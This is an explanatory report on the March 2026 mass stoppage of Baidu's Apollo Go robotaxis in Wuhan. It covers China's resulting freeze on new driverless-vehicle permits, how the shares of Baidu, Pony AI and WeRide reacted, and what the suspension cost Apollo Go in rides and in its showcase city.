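# How the Wuhan outage affected Chinese robotaxi companies and their competition

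## What happened in Wuhan, and what did the permit freeze forbid?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers hail through an app. Roughly 4,500 were running in ten Chinese cities in 2025, according to the car-news site Carscoops (2026), and the largest operator was the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service. On the evening of March 31, 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, in central China, some with passengers inside. On April 29 Bloomberg reported that China had suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, both for Baidu and for its competitors. By late July some cities had begun to issue permits again.

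### Level 4 and the companies involved

The permits cover Level 4 vehicles, on a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Millions of private cars in China have Level 2 functions, which assist a human driver. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within a defined area and under defined conditions, with no human needed to take over. Hu, writing for the financial news service Bamboo Works, describes Level 4 as the lowest level that counts as fully autonomous. Some Level 4 cars still carry a safety driver, an employee who can take control. A passenger trip without one is a fully driverless ride. If the car has trouble on such a ride, staff or systems elsewhere can give it remote assistance over a communications link.

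Baidu built its business on internet search and has worked on self-driving cars since 2013. It reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides for the last quarter of 2025, with service in 26 cities. Pony AI and WeRide are specialist self-driving companies that run robotaxis in China and abroad. Both are listed in the United States and Hong Kong, and both still lose money on robotaxis. XPeng makes electric cars and has started testing its own robotaxi on public roads. Caocao, the ride-hailing arm of the carmaker Geely, is aiming for 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. Momenta sells driving software to carmakers and had 24 of them as partners by June 2026, according to *百度离AI又远了一步* (三点水, 2026), which summarizes the share prospectus Momenta published that month. The main American rivals are Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, and Tesla.

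### How Chinese cities grant permits

National ministries set a general framework, and each city decides what to allow on its roads. A permit, which the press often calls a license, is a city's permission to test or operate Level 4 vehicles. A company that wants to work in several cities must therefore deal with each city's government separately.

厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) sets out one city's version of the process. These draft rules from the industry bureau of Xiamen, a southeastern port, are based on national trial rules from 2021 and separate three activities. "Road testing" means trying out automated driving functions on designated stretches of public road. "Demonstration application" means carrying people or goods on those roads as a trial, and "demonstration operation" means doing so as a business, though still as a pilot. The industry bureau coordinates,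 the transport bureau manages demonstration operation, and the traffic police issue temporary license plates and handle accidents.

Cities also choose which roads to open. By the end of 2025, Shanghai had opened 3,173 roads totaling about 5,239 kilometers and covering roughly a third of the city's area, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026).

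*武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists the four local decisions that matter most to a company trying to make money: permission to run without anyone at the wheel, the extent of the open roads, the right to charge fares, and approval for additional vehicles. Because even an operator with a working service needs the city's consent to add cars, regulators can halt its growth without taking any cars off the road.

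### The evening of March 31

Wuhan police began receiving calls about blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped on major roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing. Traffic and transport officers went out with Apollo Go staff to clear the cars.

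A traffic police officer said in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper that the outage had affected at least 100 vehicles. This is the usual figure, and Reuters repeated it in a story carried by GDN Online. Carscoops reported around 200, while 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary marking a hundred days since the outage, put the number at 80 to 100. "At least 100" has the most clearly identified source, though it is still one officer's estimate.

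Some passengers reached customer service much faster than others. One rider told Red Star News that the screen showed a request to stay belted in and a promise of help within five minutes. After ten minutes the rider pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reprints that account. In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger describes pressing the emergency button several times, only for the system to hang up, and calling customer service more than 20 times before getting through. Hu cites local reports of people stuck for nearly two hours.

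Early reports differed on whether the cars had locked people in. The South Korean outlet Financial News (2026) reported that a police officer at the scene said passengers could not get out. According to the same article, the emergency button unlocks the doors, but many riders thought it too dangerous to step into moving traffic. Reuters's account matches this. Being able to unlock the doors probably made little difference to passengers in the middle lane of an elevated expressway.

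Several stopped cars were hit from behind. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of such collisions. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported rear-end crashes on the Third Ring Expressway, where some cars were stopped for more than half an hour. Police reported no injuries. The next day, customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders across Wuhan.

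The outage was unusual because so many cars failed together. The cars are designed to stop under uncertainty. When dozens do so at once, however, they create a traffic hazard, as the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr pointed out and 김 (2026) relayed to Korean readers in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Early on April 1, the Wuhan traffic police preliminarily attributed the outage to a "system failure". That phrase could cover many causes, and the press has offered more specific explanations that are not all consistent with one another.

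Most explanations of the outage involve a lost connection. Apollo Go's customer service agents spoke of network abnormalities, EVMagz reported. The officer in Financial News said that signals to around 100 robotaxis had cut out at the same time. Experts consulted by Internet Info Agency thought a break in communication links had probably disabled the remote support the cars relied on. The hundred-day commentary in 凤凰网 states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stops the vehicle where it is. Industry insiders quoted by The Paper said, less specifically, that some unexpected event had set off a built-in safety check. They compared the outage with December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in place.

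According to an unnamed source cited by Carscoops, Baidu's engineers instead ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. That is hard to reconcile with a lost connection, because the cars needed a working link to receive the order, though the link could have failed afterward. If the cars froze because they lost contact, they need to be able to pull over safely on their own, whereas if someone sent a bad command, Baidu needs tighter control over who can issue an instruction to the whole fleet. More sources support the lost-connection account, including a named Baidu channel, but none of them has produced technical evidence.

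On April 2 an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the outage and would publish their findings. On Baidu's May 18 earnings call, the closest its chief executive, Robin Li, came to an explanation was to mention "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" (Baidu, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, and FintecDaily reported on September 5 that Baidu still had not. Baidu's third-quarter update of November 16, as summarized by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, covers robotaxi progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but does not mention Wuhan.

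### From self-inspections to a freeze

The government made its first national response publicly on April 14. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), departments of the ministries of industry and information technology, public security, and transport held a joint meeting on road tests of "intelligent connected vehicles", the official term for cars with automated driving and data links. They told local authorities to assess themselves in light of recent safety incidents, identify the main problems and correct them. Reuters tied the order to the Wuhan outage (Wang and Woo, 2026). In another recent incident, in December 2025, a robotaxi run by the company Hello struck two pedestrians in the city of Zhuzhou, which suspended the service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

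Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the three ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had also met eight of the largest autonomous-driving firms and demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection."

None of this banned new permits. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the April 14 meeting as a campaign for "regulated and orderly" testing and did not mention permits. The freeze became known only on April 29, through a Bloomberg report that The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who were not authorized to speak publicly. The three ministries did not reply to its questions. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, said the same day that it could not immediately verify the report.

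The industry ministry announced the self-inspections itself, but the exact terms of the freeze, including its start date, come only from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Later events fit Bloomberg's account, since the financial magazine Caixin, as cited by 虎嗅网, reported that several robotaxi companies slowed their expansion after the inspections began.

### What it blocked and what it left alone

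According to Bloomberg's sources, the freeze barred self-driving companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects, or expanding to new cities. It applied to Level 4 vehicles, so it did not affect the Level 2 driver assistance in ordinary private cars.

Services that already had permits could continue. Pony AI told reporters that its robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally, and WeRide said the same of its Chinese services, which covered more than 1,000 square kilometers. Baidu's Wuhan fleet was off the road under a separate, local measure while the city investigated.

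It is less clear how strictly officials applied the freeze. Pony AI also said that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou, two cities it had yet to enter, were going ahead as planned. A company can hire staff and map streets without a new permit, so the statement is consistent with Bloomberg's report, but it suggests that the freeze delayed openings more than it stopped preparations for them. Local rule-making also continued. On May 6, a week after the news broke, three agencies in the southwestern city of Chongqing issued *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, 2026), trial rules for testing vehicles of Level 3 and above on expressways. The document is not evidence that Chongqing granted permits during the freeze.

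Nobody outside the government knew in April how long the freeze would last. Hu expected the pause to set back China's robotaxi program "perhaps by up to a year or more". The freeze itself was much shorter. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits then began to return gradually in some cities, according to Bloomberg's second report, which The Star ran as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. The French technology site Numerama had reported the news by July 23, less than three months after Bloomberg's first report, in San Vicente's (2026) article *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

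One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. The freeze had ruled out new test projects like this one, by a company other than the established operators, so the permit is a better sign of a real reopening than a renewal for an existing fleet would have been. Shenzhen had also amended its regulations to lower the barriers to entry and to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. Bloomberg again relied on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry again did not respond. Bloomberg's report described a gradual return in some cities and gave no date by which every city would be issuing permits.

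### The earlier pause

China had also frozen robotaxi permits in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go that year because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Regulators stopped approvals to calm the public and resumed them several months later, in early 2025. Bloomberg mentioned this episode in The Star and counted the 2026 freeze as at least the second pause to follow a Baidu-related incident.

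Permits were held up in 2024 and 2026 for different reasons. In 2024, robotaxis were successful enough to threaten people's jobs. The 2026 freeze followed a technical failure, and regulators tied it to a safety review that could be completed. This gave companies a clearer way out than in 2024, when the objection was to robotaxis themselves and no inspection could resolve it. Both times, trouble at Baidu in a single city held up permits for companies that had no part in it.

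## How far did robotaxi shares fall, and which fell most?

On April 29, the day Bloomberg reported the permit freeze, Pony AI's Hong Kong shares fell 5.5%, WeRide's 4.7% and Baidu's 2.8%. A common summary reverses this order and has Baidu falling furthest, because it uses prices that reporters took before the market closed. Baidu did lose the most market value, since it was worth about ten times as much as Pony AI. By the end of November, Pony AI and WeRide were each worth less than 40% of their value just before the report.

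### Early prices and closing prices

Baidu fell the most, by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong, while Pony AI and WeRide each fell around 2%, according to Bloomberg's first report, carried by The Star. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) summarized this as a 3.9% fall for Baidu and "smaller declines" for its rivals. Stocktwits, an American site for retail investors, also reported that Baidu dropped nearly 4% and pulled its rivals down.

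The words "as much as" refer to an intraday low, the lowest price a share reaches during a trading day. This can be far from the closing price, and in a story written during trading it is only the lowest price so far. Bloomberg's early version also compared Baidu's low with roughly where its two rivals were trading at the time. Semafor published its item at 7:58 a.m. in New York, almost four hours after the Hong Kong market closed.

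Baidu's shares fell by more than 3.9% at one point that day. etnet (2026), a Hong Kong market-news service, quoted them at HK$118.9 at 11:38 a.m., down 3.6%, and at HK$116.9 at 2:28 p.m., down 5.2%. Both quotes imply a previous close of about HK$123.3. The shares then recovered nearly half of the loss in the last hour and a half of trading.

Later reports gave falls of 2.8%, 5.5% and 4.7%. Alvarez (2026) published these figures the same day in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, citing Bloomberg, and Hu used them too. For Baidu, 2.8% matches the close. 價值研究社 (2026) wrote in *Hong Kong Market Close*, a review posted after trading ended, that Baidu fell about 2.8% because of the permit report.

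The figures for Pony AI and WeRide are very probably closing prices, because they appear beside Baidu's closing figure and seem to come from the same Bloomberg update. Neither Alvarez nor Hu says so explicitly.

### Allowing for a rising market

The three companies fell on a good day for Hong Kong shares. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks 30 large technology companies listed in the city, gained 1.72% to close at 4,910, according to RTHK's *HK stocks close 1.68pc higher* (2026). A market-adjusted return allows for this. It is a share's percentage change minus the change that the wider market's movement would predict:

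market-adjusted return = share's change − (beta × index's change)

Beta measures how strongly a share tends to respond to the market. A share with a beta of 2 usually moves 2% when the index moves 1%. The simplest calculation assumes a beta of 1 for every company, so the predicted gain for each is 1.72%, the same as the index's. Baidu fell 2.8%, which is about 4.5 percentage points below that prediction. Pony AI was 7.2 points below it and WeRide 6.4. Using the broader Hang Seng Index, which rose 1.68%, gives almost identical results.

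| | Baidu | Pony AI | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early report | down as much as 3.9% | down about 2% | down about 2% |
| Later figure | −2.8% | −5.5% | −4.7% |
| Market-adjusted return, beta of 1 | −4.5% | −7.2% | −6.4% |
| Estimated market value lost | HK$9 billion | HK$1.9 billion | HK$1 billion |

A beta of 1 is probably too low for Pony AI. M1, an American investment platform, listed a beta of about 4 for Pony AI's US shares in the autumn. That figure was probably calculated against an American index, so it does not apply directly to Hong Kong in April, but it suggests that Pony AI's shares move more than the market. If so, they would normally have risen by more than 1.72% on April 29, and their adjusted fall was larger than 7.2%. For Baidu's adjusted fall to be as large, its beta would have to exceed Pony AI's by about 1.6. That is unlikely for a much larger and older company, so the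 ranking should hold.

The sizes of the falls are less certain than their ranking. Part of the index's gain on April 29 was a rebound from a 2.28% fall the day before (RTHK, 2026). Over the two days, the index slipped by about 0.6%, so a calculation covering both would have needed almost no adjustment for the market. The gain also had little to do with robotaxis. 價值研究社 credits policy signals from the Communist Party's Politburo and good quarterly results, and names the electric-car maker Nio, up nearly 9%, as the index's biggest gainer.

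The last row of the table is an estimate that assumes the company has roughly 2.7 billion shares in issue. Baidu's 2.8% fall from HK$123.3 was about HK$3.45 a share, or about HK$9 billion (US$1.2 billion) in total. At the low point that etnet recorded, the loss was about HK$17 billion.

The Star reported that Pony AI's US shares were down around 30% for the year when the freeze became known. Equibles, a stock-data site, listed them at $6.07 on October 7, down 58.1% for the year, which implies a starting price of about $14.50. A 30% decline from there gives roughly $10.10 just before the freeze report. M1 lists 434 million shares, so the company was worth about US$4.4 billion, or HK$34 billion, at that price, and 5.5% of that is HK$1.9 billion.

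WeRide's closest known share price is from April 27. AASTOCKS (2026) reported that the shares rose HK$1.58, or 7.8%, that day, which implies a price of HK$21.80. The June price and market value in Google Finance's *WeRide Inc* imply about 990 million shares. These figures suggest that WeRide was worth nearly HK$22 billion and lost about HK$1 billion when its shares fell.

### Did the specialists fall more because they depend on robotaxis?

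The obvious explanation for the order is how much each company relies on robotaxis. Pony AI and WeRide are self-driving companies whose prospects rest mainly on them, while Baidu earns its money mostly from advertising and cloud computing. The freeze barred companies from adding cars or entering new cities, which would likely hurt firms most when their value depends on future growth.

Robotaxis matter more to what investors expect from Pony AI and WeRide than to the companies' current sales. AJ Bell's *Pony AI Inc (PONY)* put Pony AI's market value at $5.07 billion on April 17, and StockAlarm listed its revenue over the previous twelve months as $90 million. Investors were paying about 56 times annual sales, which makes sense only if they expected the business to become many times larger. Both companies also have other businesses. Pony AI runs self-driving trucks and licenses its software,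 and WeRide makes driverless buses, delivery vans and street sweepers, as well as driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars.

Baidu does not publish Apollo Go's revenue or profit, as Hu points out, so outsiders cannot calculate Baidu's exposure exactly. Stocktwits describes the service as still a small part of Baidu's operations.

Exposure to robotaxis explains the order of the falls but explains their size poorly. If the news reduced the value of every robotaxi business by the same proportion, and Pony AI had only a robotaxi business, the reduction would be 7.2%, Pony AI's market-adjusted fall. Baidu's adjusted fall of 4.5% would then mean that robotaxis made up more than 60% of its value, or about half using the unadjusted figures. Neither share is plausible for a company that relies on search advertising and cloud services. Baidu's adjusted loss in market value was about HK$15 billion,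 around two-thirds of WeRide's entire market value.

Baidu's shares therefore fell much further than one would expect from its exposure to robotaxis. One likely reason is that the same report covered the suspension of Baidu's Wuhan service, while its rivals' services were running normally. Investors may also have valued Apollo Go at far more than its current sales would suggest, or sold Baidu shares for reasons unrelated to cars.

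Ordinary volatility could account for much of the gap between the companies. AlphaQuery's *Pony AI Inc* lists the annualized 30-day volatility of Pony AI's US shares as 0.99 on April 20. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 6%, so a 5.5% fall was ordinary for Pony AI.

WeRide's shares were somewhat less volatile. They typically moved about 3.4% a day between the start of January and March 13, according to the daily closes in Stoculator's *WeRide Inc. Class A (0800.HK) HKSE*. Even so, they fell by at least 4.7% on five of those 48 trading days, well before the Wuhan outage. They had also jumped 7.8% two days before the freeze report, after the company launched a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, so some holders may simply have been taking profits.

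Baidu's shares can also move a lot in a day. They rose 7% on a Thursday in mid-April, when the Hang Seng Tech Index gained 3.67%, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng reaches 26394 points as tech stocks rally*.

Three companies on one day are too few to establish why one fell further than another. The 0.8-percentage-point gap between Pony AI and WeRide is well within the normal daily variation of either share. The price changes also don't measure how much damage the freeze did, because they reflect only how investors' expectations changed that day, and some investors had probably changed theirs already. The government had publicly ordered self-inspections two weeks earlier, so by April 29 an investor could easily have guessed that new permits would be slow in coming.

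There is better evidence that the report moved the shares at all. Baidu was one of the few companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index to fall, and all three robotaxi operators dropped on a day when most technology shares rose, so the report very likely contributed.

### The outage, the US session and the return of permits

The outage on March 31 seems to have hurt the specialists' shares less than the freeze report did. WeRide closed at HK$17.36 on March 13, and AASTOCKS's figures imply a price about 16% higher, HK$20.22, just before the jump on April 27. Those dates are too far apart to isolate the reaction on April 1. The shares may well have dipped that day, but if they did, they had recovered within four weeks.

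Pony AI's US shares rose 6.6% to $11.69 on April 17, according to AJ Bell. The investment bank Goldman Sachs began covering the company with a buy recommendation that day. CnEVPost's *Pony AI (HKEX: 2026)* lists other good news between April 7 and April 20: a permission in Singapore, a commercial launch in Croatia and driverless cars in Dubai. Baidu's shares also rose 7% in one day in mid-April, so there is little sign that investors were still selling robotaxi shares because of the Wuhan outage by then. The outage became a problem for shares across the industry when it led to a permit freeze.

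US trading on April 29 mostly repeated what had happened in Hong Kong. Stocktwits reported Pony AI's US shares down 5.7% and WeRide's down 2.8% in the overnight session, which runs while Hong Kong is open. Baidu's fell about 3.0% on the day, according to Rallies' *Baidu drops as China pauses new Level 4 robotaxi permits* (2026). A company's Hong Kong and US shares are claims on the same business, so their prices stay close together, and a fall in New York after one in Hong Kong largely reflects the same loss. Adding Baidu's 2.8% fall in Hong Kong to its 3.0% fall in New York would therefore count that loss twice. WeRide was the exception, since its US shares had fallen much less when Stocktwits checked than its Hong Kong shares had by their close. Overnight trading is thin, and the quote may have been taken before the worst of the Hong Kong fall.

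By July 23, trade publications were reporting that mainland China had resumed issuing robotaxi permits, as in AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. On the afternoon of July 24, WeRide's shares were at HK$14.72, down 4.4% from the previous close, according to Bamboo Works' *WeRide Inc. (0800.HK)*. They had fallen by almost the same percentage on the day of the freeze report. If the freeze had been holding the shares down, news that permits were being issued again should have lifted them.

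The shares may have failed to rebound because investors already expected the permits after the safety review ended in late June. The permits were also returning only gradually, and one of the first went to Momenta, a new competitor for the companies that already had fleets. Still, the 4.4% fall on news of the permits is another reason not to read too much into the earlier 4.7% fall on bad news.

### Analysts left their forecasts mostly alone

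Analysts who follow a company publish a recommendation and a price target, usually the share price they expect in twelve months. If they had thought the freeze had seriously harmed Pony AI or WeRide, they would have cut their targets in May.

The investment bank Macquarie, by contrast, raised its price target for WeRide from HK$40 to HK$42 on May 15, in the middle of the freeze, and returned it to HK$40 on June 5. The market-data page *WeRide Inc (0800)* lists both changes; the number in brackets is the Hong Kong stock code. Macquarie's target for Pony AI was HK$198 in late March. The equivalent page, *Pony AI Inc (2026)*, shows it at HK$191, less than 4% lower, when Macquarie next trimmed it on August 19. The bank had cut that target by 14% in February, before the outage and the freeze.

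Analysts' recommendations did not weaken either. Google Finance's *Pony AI Inc* counted eight analysts on June 8, all of whom rated the company a buy. A week later, all 11 analysts covering WeRide rated it a buy. In August the French bank BNP Paribas upgraded Pony AI's US shares to a buy, and Bank of America repeated its buy rating with a target of $17, Google Finance shows. The shares were then trading at about $7.55.

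The serious cuts to price targets came in November, just after both companies published third-quarter results. Macquarie cut its target for Pony AI from HK$188 to HK$104 on November 20, and its target for WeRide from HK$40 to HK$22.70 four days later. Citi cut its WeRide target less, from HK$39.60 to HK$36.10. Analysts had begun lowering their forecasts of Pony AI's earnings on July 28, according to the research firm TheScreener's analysis in TradeDirect's *Pony AI Sp ADR*. Cities had started granting permits again by then, so fear of a prolonged freeze doesn't explain the revisions well.

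Price targets are weak evidence because analysts tend to be optimistic and slow to revise them. At the end of November, all 11 analysts covering Pony AI in Hong Kong still recommended buying it. Their average target of HK$148.78 was more than five times the market price.

Forecasts for the whole Chinese market are even less informative about the freeze, because they were probably made before it. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that the country's robotaxi industry would be worth 83.1 billion yuan (US$12.2 billion) by 2030. Bloomberg quoted that figure in the article that broke the news of the freeze, so Soochow must have made the estimate without knowing about it. Hu mentions projections that China's robotaxi fleet would nearly triple in 2026, and adds that they probably predate the outage as well.

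### The shares from January to the end of November

WeRide's US shares had fallen almost 10% since the start of the year and Pony AI's around 30%, according to The Star. Most of the decline came before news of the freeze. WeRide's Hong Kong shares fell by about a quarter, from HK$23.00 at the end of December to HK$17.36 on March 13, then regained most of the loss by late April. Pony AI's US shares closed at $11.55 on April 20 and, on the estimate above, had already fallen to about $10.10 when Bloomberg reported the freeze. They closed at $9.87 on April 30, down 15% in ten days.

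Baidu's share price is less useful for tracking robotaxis over a longer period, because its other businesses affect the price more. It rose 4.33% on May 7, more than it had lost on April 29, but Leung's *Hong Kong stocks gain at the end of Thursdays trading day* reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index gained 3.06% that day and other large internet companies rose too.

Pony AI's shares kept falling for the first half of May, including a 5.7% drop to $8.29 on May 15, according to YCharts' *Pony.ai, Inc. (PONY)*. The Hong Kong shares then recovered to HK$76.95 on May 28, within about 3% of their estimated value before the freeze report, according to Stock Analysis' *Pony AI Inc. (HKG:2026)*. They had regained about half of what they lost on April 29, with the freeze still in force. The company had raised its robotaxi revenue target on May 26, and Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets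 despite regulatory pause* (2026) reported that both specialists were still adding cars.

The recovery did not last. Pony AI fell 4.3% to HK$71.00 on June 8, and WeRide was at HK$16.53 by June 15. Global Times' *WeRide, Pony.ai, based in Chinese mainland, now included in Hong Kong Stock* (2026) reported that both companies had joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland Chinese investors buy Hong Kong shares, on June 4. WeRide expected this to widen its investor base, which would normally help a share price.

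Pony AI's steepest losses came after permits had started to return. Its US shares fell from $7.58 on July 28 to $6.07 on October 7 and $4.93 on October 16. A wider fall in technology shares may explain some of this. Equibles groups Pony AI with information technology services companies, and four large ones on its list, including IBM and Accenture, lost between 26% and 41% in the year to October 7. But these companies have little in common with a robotaxi operator, and Pony AI fell much further than any of them.

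As of November 30, Pony AI traded at HK$26.86 in Hong Kong, down 75% in a year, with a market value of HK$11.8 billion. Its market value was about equal to its net assets, down from more than twice net assets in mid-May. WeRide traded at HK$8.19, down 60% in a year, with a market value of HK$8.1 billion.

The two companies had together lost about HK$36 billion in market value since late April. Their combined loss on April 29 was around HK$2.9 billion, or 8% of that. It is hard to blame the freeze for much of the rest of Pony AI's loss, because its shares were within about 3% of their pre-report value by late May and lost more than half their value after late July.

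The freeze's effect on WeRide is less clear. About half of WeRide's fall, from HK$21.80 to HK$14.72, came between the freeze report and the return of permits. The freeze may have contributed, but HK$21.80 was the peak of a rapid spring rally, and by mid-June the share was only 5% below its mid-March price. Both companies' shares were still volatile at the end of November. In the last session before the November 30 quotes, Pony AI gained 6.9% and WeRide 6.4%, each more than it had lost on the day of the freeze report.

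## What did the outage cost Baidu's robotaxi service?

Apollo Go gave about 1 million fully driverless rides in the second quarter of 2026, down from 3.2 million in the first. Its Wuhan service, the largest it had in China, took no orders for about four months and had only partly resumed by late November. The lost fares were tiny for a company Baidu's size. The suspension did more harm by halting service in the city Baidu had cited as proof that a robotaxi can cover its running costs.

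### Rides before and after

The outage came on the last evening of the first quarter, so it barely affected that quarter's count. The service was closed in Wuhan when the second quarter began.

| Quarter | Rides | Average per week | Total since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 million | 236,000 | over 17 million (November) |
| Q4 2025 | 3.4 million | 259,000 | over 20 million (February) |
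| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | 249,000 | over 22 million (April) |
| Q2 2026 | around 1 million | 77,000 | over 23 million (June) |

The weekly averages are the quarterly counts divided by the number of weeks. They understate how busy the service was just before the outage, because Apollo Go had its best week in March, with more than 350,000 rides. The second-quarter average was less than 25% of that.

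TechNode's *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI revenue grows over 50* (2025) gives the ride count for the third quarter of 2025 and reports a 212% increase from a year earlier. That implies about 1 million rides in the third quarter of 2024, so Apollo Go's volume had fallen back to its level of almost two years earlier.

Baidu used to report ride numbers prominently. The robotaxi section of its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) opens with the quarterly count, the weekly peak and the total since launch. Baidu (2026) left all three out of its second-quarter results on August 18. Robin Li gave the quarterly count and the total on the earnings call that day, so Baidu disclosed the fall in quarterly rides only on the call.

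The quarterly count that Li gave on the call fits a rough estimate from Baidu's cumulative totals, which were over 22 million rides as of April and over 23 million as of June. If Baidu rounded both totals down to the nearest million, Apollo Go added fewer than 2 million rides in between. That interval was closer to two months than four, although Baidu published the second total in August. Li's count is more precise, but it differs slightly from the totals because it covers only fully driverless rides, while they include all rides that Apollo Go has given the public.

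Li said that "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations" had temporarily reduced the number of rides. He did not name the cities, and he did not mention Wuhan or the outage in his prepared remarks. If Wuhan alone had caused the fall, it would have supplied more than two-thirds of Apollo Go's driverless rides. Li spoke of several cities, so Wuhan's share could well have been smaller.

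The national permit freeze explains little of the fall, because it left existing services running. But it may have made the loss harder to offset, since Apollo Go could not add cars elsewhere in China while its Wuhan cars stood idle.

### The lost fares

Baidu includes robotaxis in its AI business but does not report their revenue separately. The three revenue lines it does report for that business (cloud infrastructure, applications and marketing services) add up to 12.4 billion yuan for the second quarter. The stated total is 12.5 billion, and rounding could explain the difference. Unless Baidu counts robotaxi fares somewhere else, they are too small to be visible in these figures.

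A competitor's figures allow a rough estimate of Apollo Go's lost revenue. According to 虎嗅网, Pony AI reported 23 orders and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day in Shenzhen, or about 15 yuan a ride. If Apollo Go had matched its first-quarter volume, it would have given 2.2 million more rides in the second quarter than it did, worth about 33 million yuan (just under US$5 million) at that rate. If it had kept up the pace of its best March week for the whole quarter, it would have given about 3.5 million more rides, worth about 53 million yuan.

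Either sum is less than 0.2% of Baidu's revenue for the quarter, which was 31.3 billion yuan. Apollo Go's fares in Wuhan may have differed considerably from Pony AI's in Shenzhen, but even if they were three times as high, the loss would be below 1% of revenue. The estimate also excludes what Baidu spent on refunds, repairs and its safety review. The HK$9 billion that Baidu lost in market value on April 29 still cannot reflect one quarter's fares. To the extent that robotaxis caused that drop, investors were lowering their expectations of what the service would earn years from now.

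### Why Wuhan mattered

Those expectations depended heavily on Wuhan. Apollo Go began fully driverless commercial service there in August 2022. The operating area grew to 3,000 square kilometers, and a car could complete up to 20 rides on a busy day, according to FintecDaily.

In August 2025 Li told investors that Apollo Go had reached unit-economics breakeven in Wuhan, meaning that the fares from one vehicle covered the direct costs of operating it. Apollo Go as a whole could still have been losing money, and companies differ in which costs they count. Still, few robotaxi services could report the same result, and Apollo Go reported it for a large city with difficult traffic.

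Cheaper cars helped. Baidu said in 2024 that its sixth-generation vehicle, the RT6, cost 204,600 yuan (about US$30,000), 60% less than the previous model.

The rest depended on local conditions that are harder to rebuild after a shutdown. According to 虎嗅网's analysis, a robotaxi service needs many orders close together and a fleet of the right size. If the fleet is too small, passengers wait a long time and cars drive a long way empty to reach them, while a fleet that is too large leaves each car with fewer orders. The locations of pickup points, charging stations and repair shops determine how many hours a day a car can earn money.

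A suspension disrupts most of this at once. Regular customers find other ways to get to work, while the company still pays for at least some of its depots and staff. When service returns in only a few districts, the cars can no longer take passengers across the city or serve the busiest areas. Wuhan's breakeven result was for a citywide network, so it is weak evidence of how the smaller service that reopened in August performs.

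Baidu told investors on its November 2025 earnings call that some cities had already reached positive unit economics and that it expected more to follow in 2026, according to StatementDog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Wuhan is the one Baidu named, and analysts treat it as the model for other cities.

### A slow and partial return

The cars had still not come back by late June, according to 王 (2026), *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, whose headline describes Wuhan residents as calling for their return. On July 9, 凤凰网's hundred-day commentary reported that most of the fleet was parked in out-of-the-way lots under sunshade covers. The commentary is a self-published column with no named source, but it agrees with the other accounts from the period.

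The first reports of passengers booking cars again came in early August. On August 3, 凤凰网 relayed a report that people could hail them in the Economic and Technological Development Zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. Baidu made no announcement that day, and residents found out by trying the app and posting the results.

Service varied a good deal between districts. Users in the development zone completed their trips. In Caidian the app accepted orders, but people waited a long time without getting a car, FintecDaily reported in September. Industry insiders told the outlet that this was a small trial that kept to suburban roads, where traffic is lighter, and avoided the crowded center. Suburban roads are a sensible place to restart a fleet that had blocked expressways, but demand there is likely to be lowest.

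Li was more upbeat on August 18. He said that operations in the affected cities had "begun to resume on a stronger footing", and he was confident rides would "regain momentum over the coming quarters". What passengers found is consistent with service having only begun to resume.

Official comments from November suggest that progress since then has been slow. Around the time of Baidu's third-quarter results, Wuhan authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was road-testing in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial pilot service, according to 虎嗅网. This seems to conflict with the August reports that people in the same zone were already taking rides.

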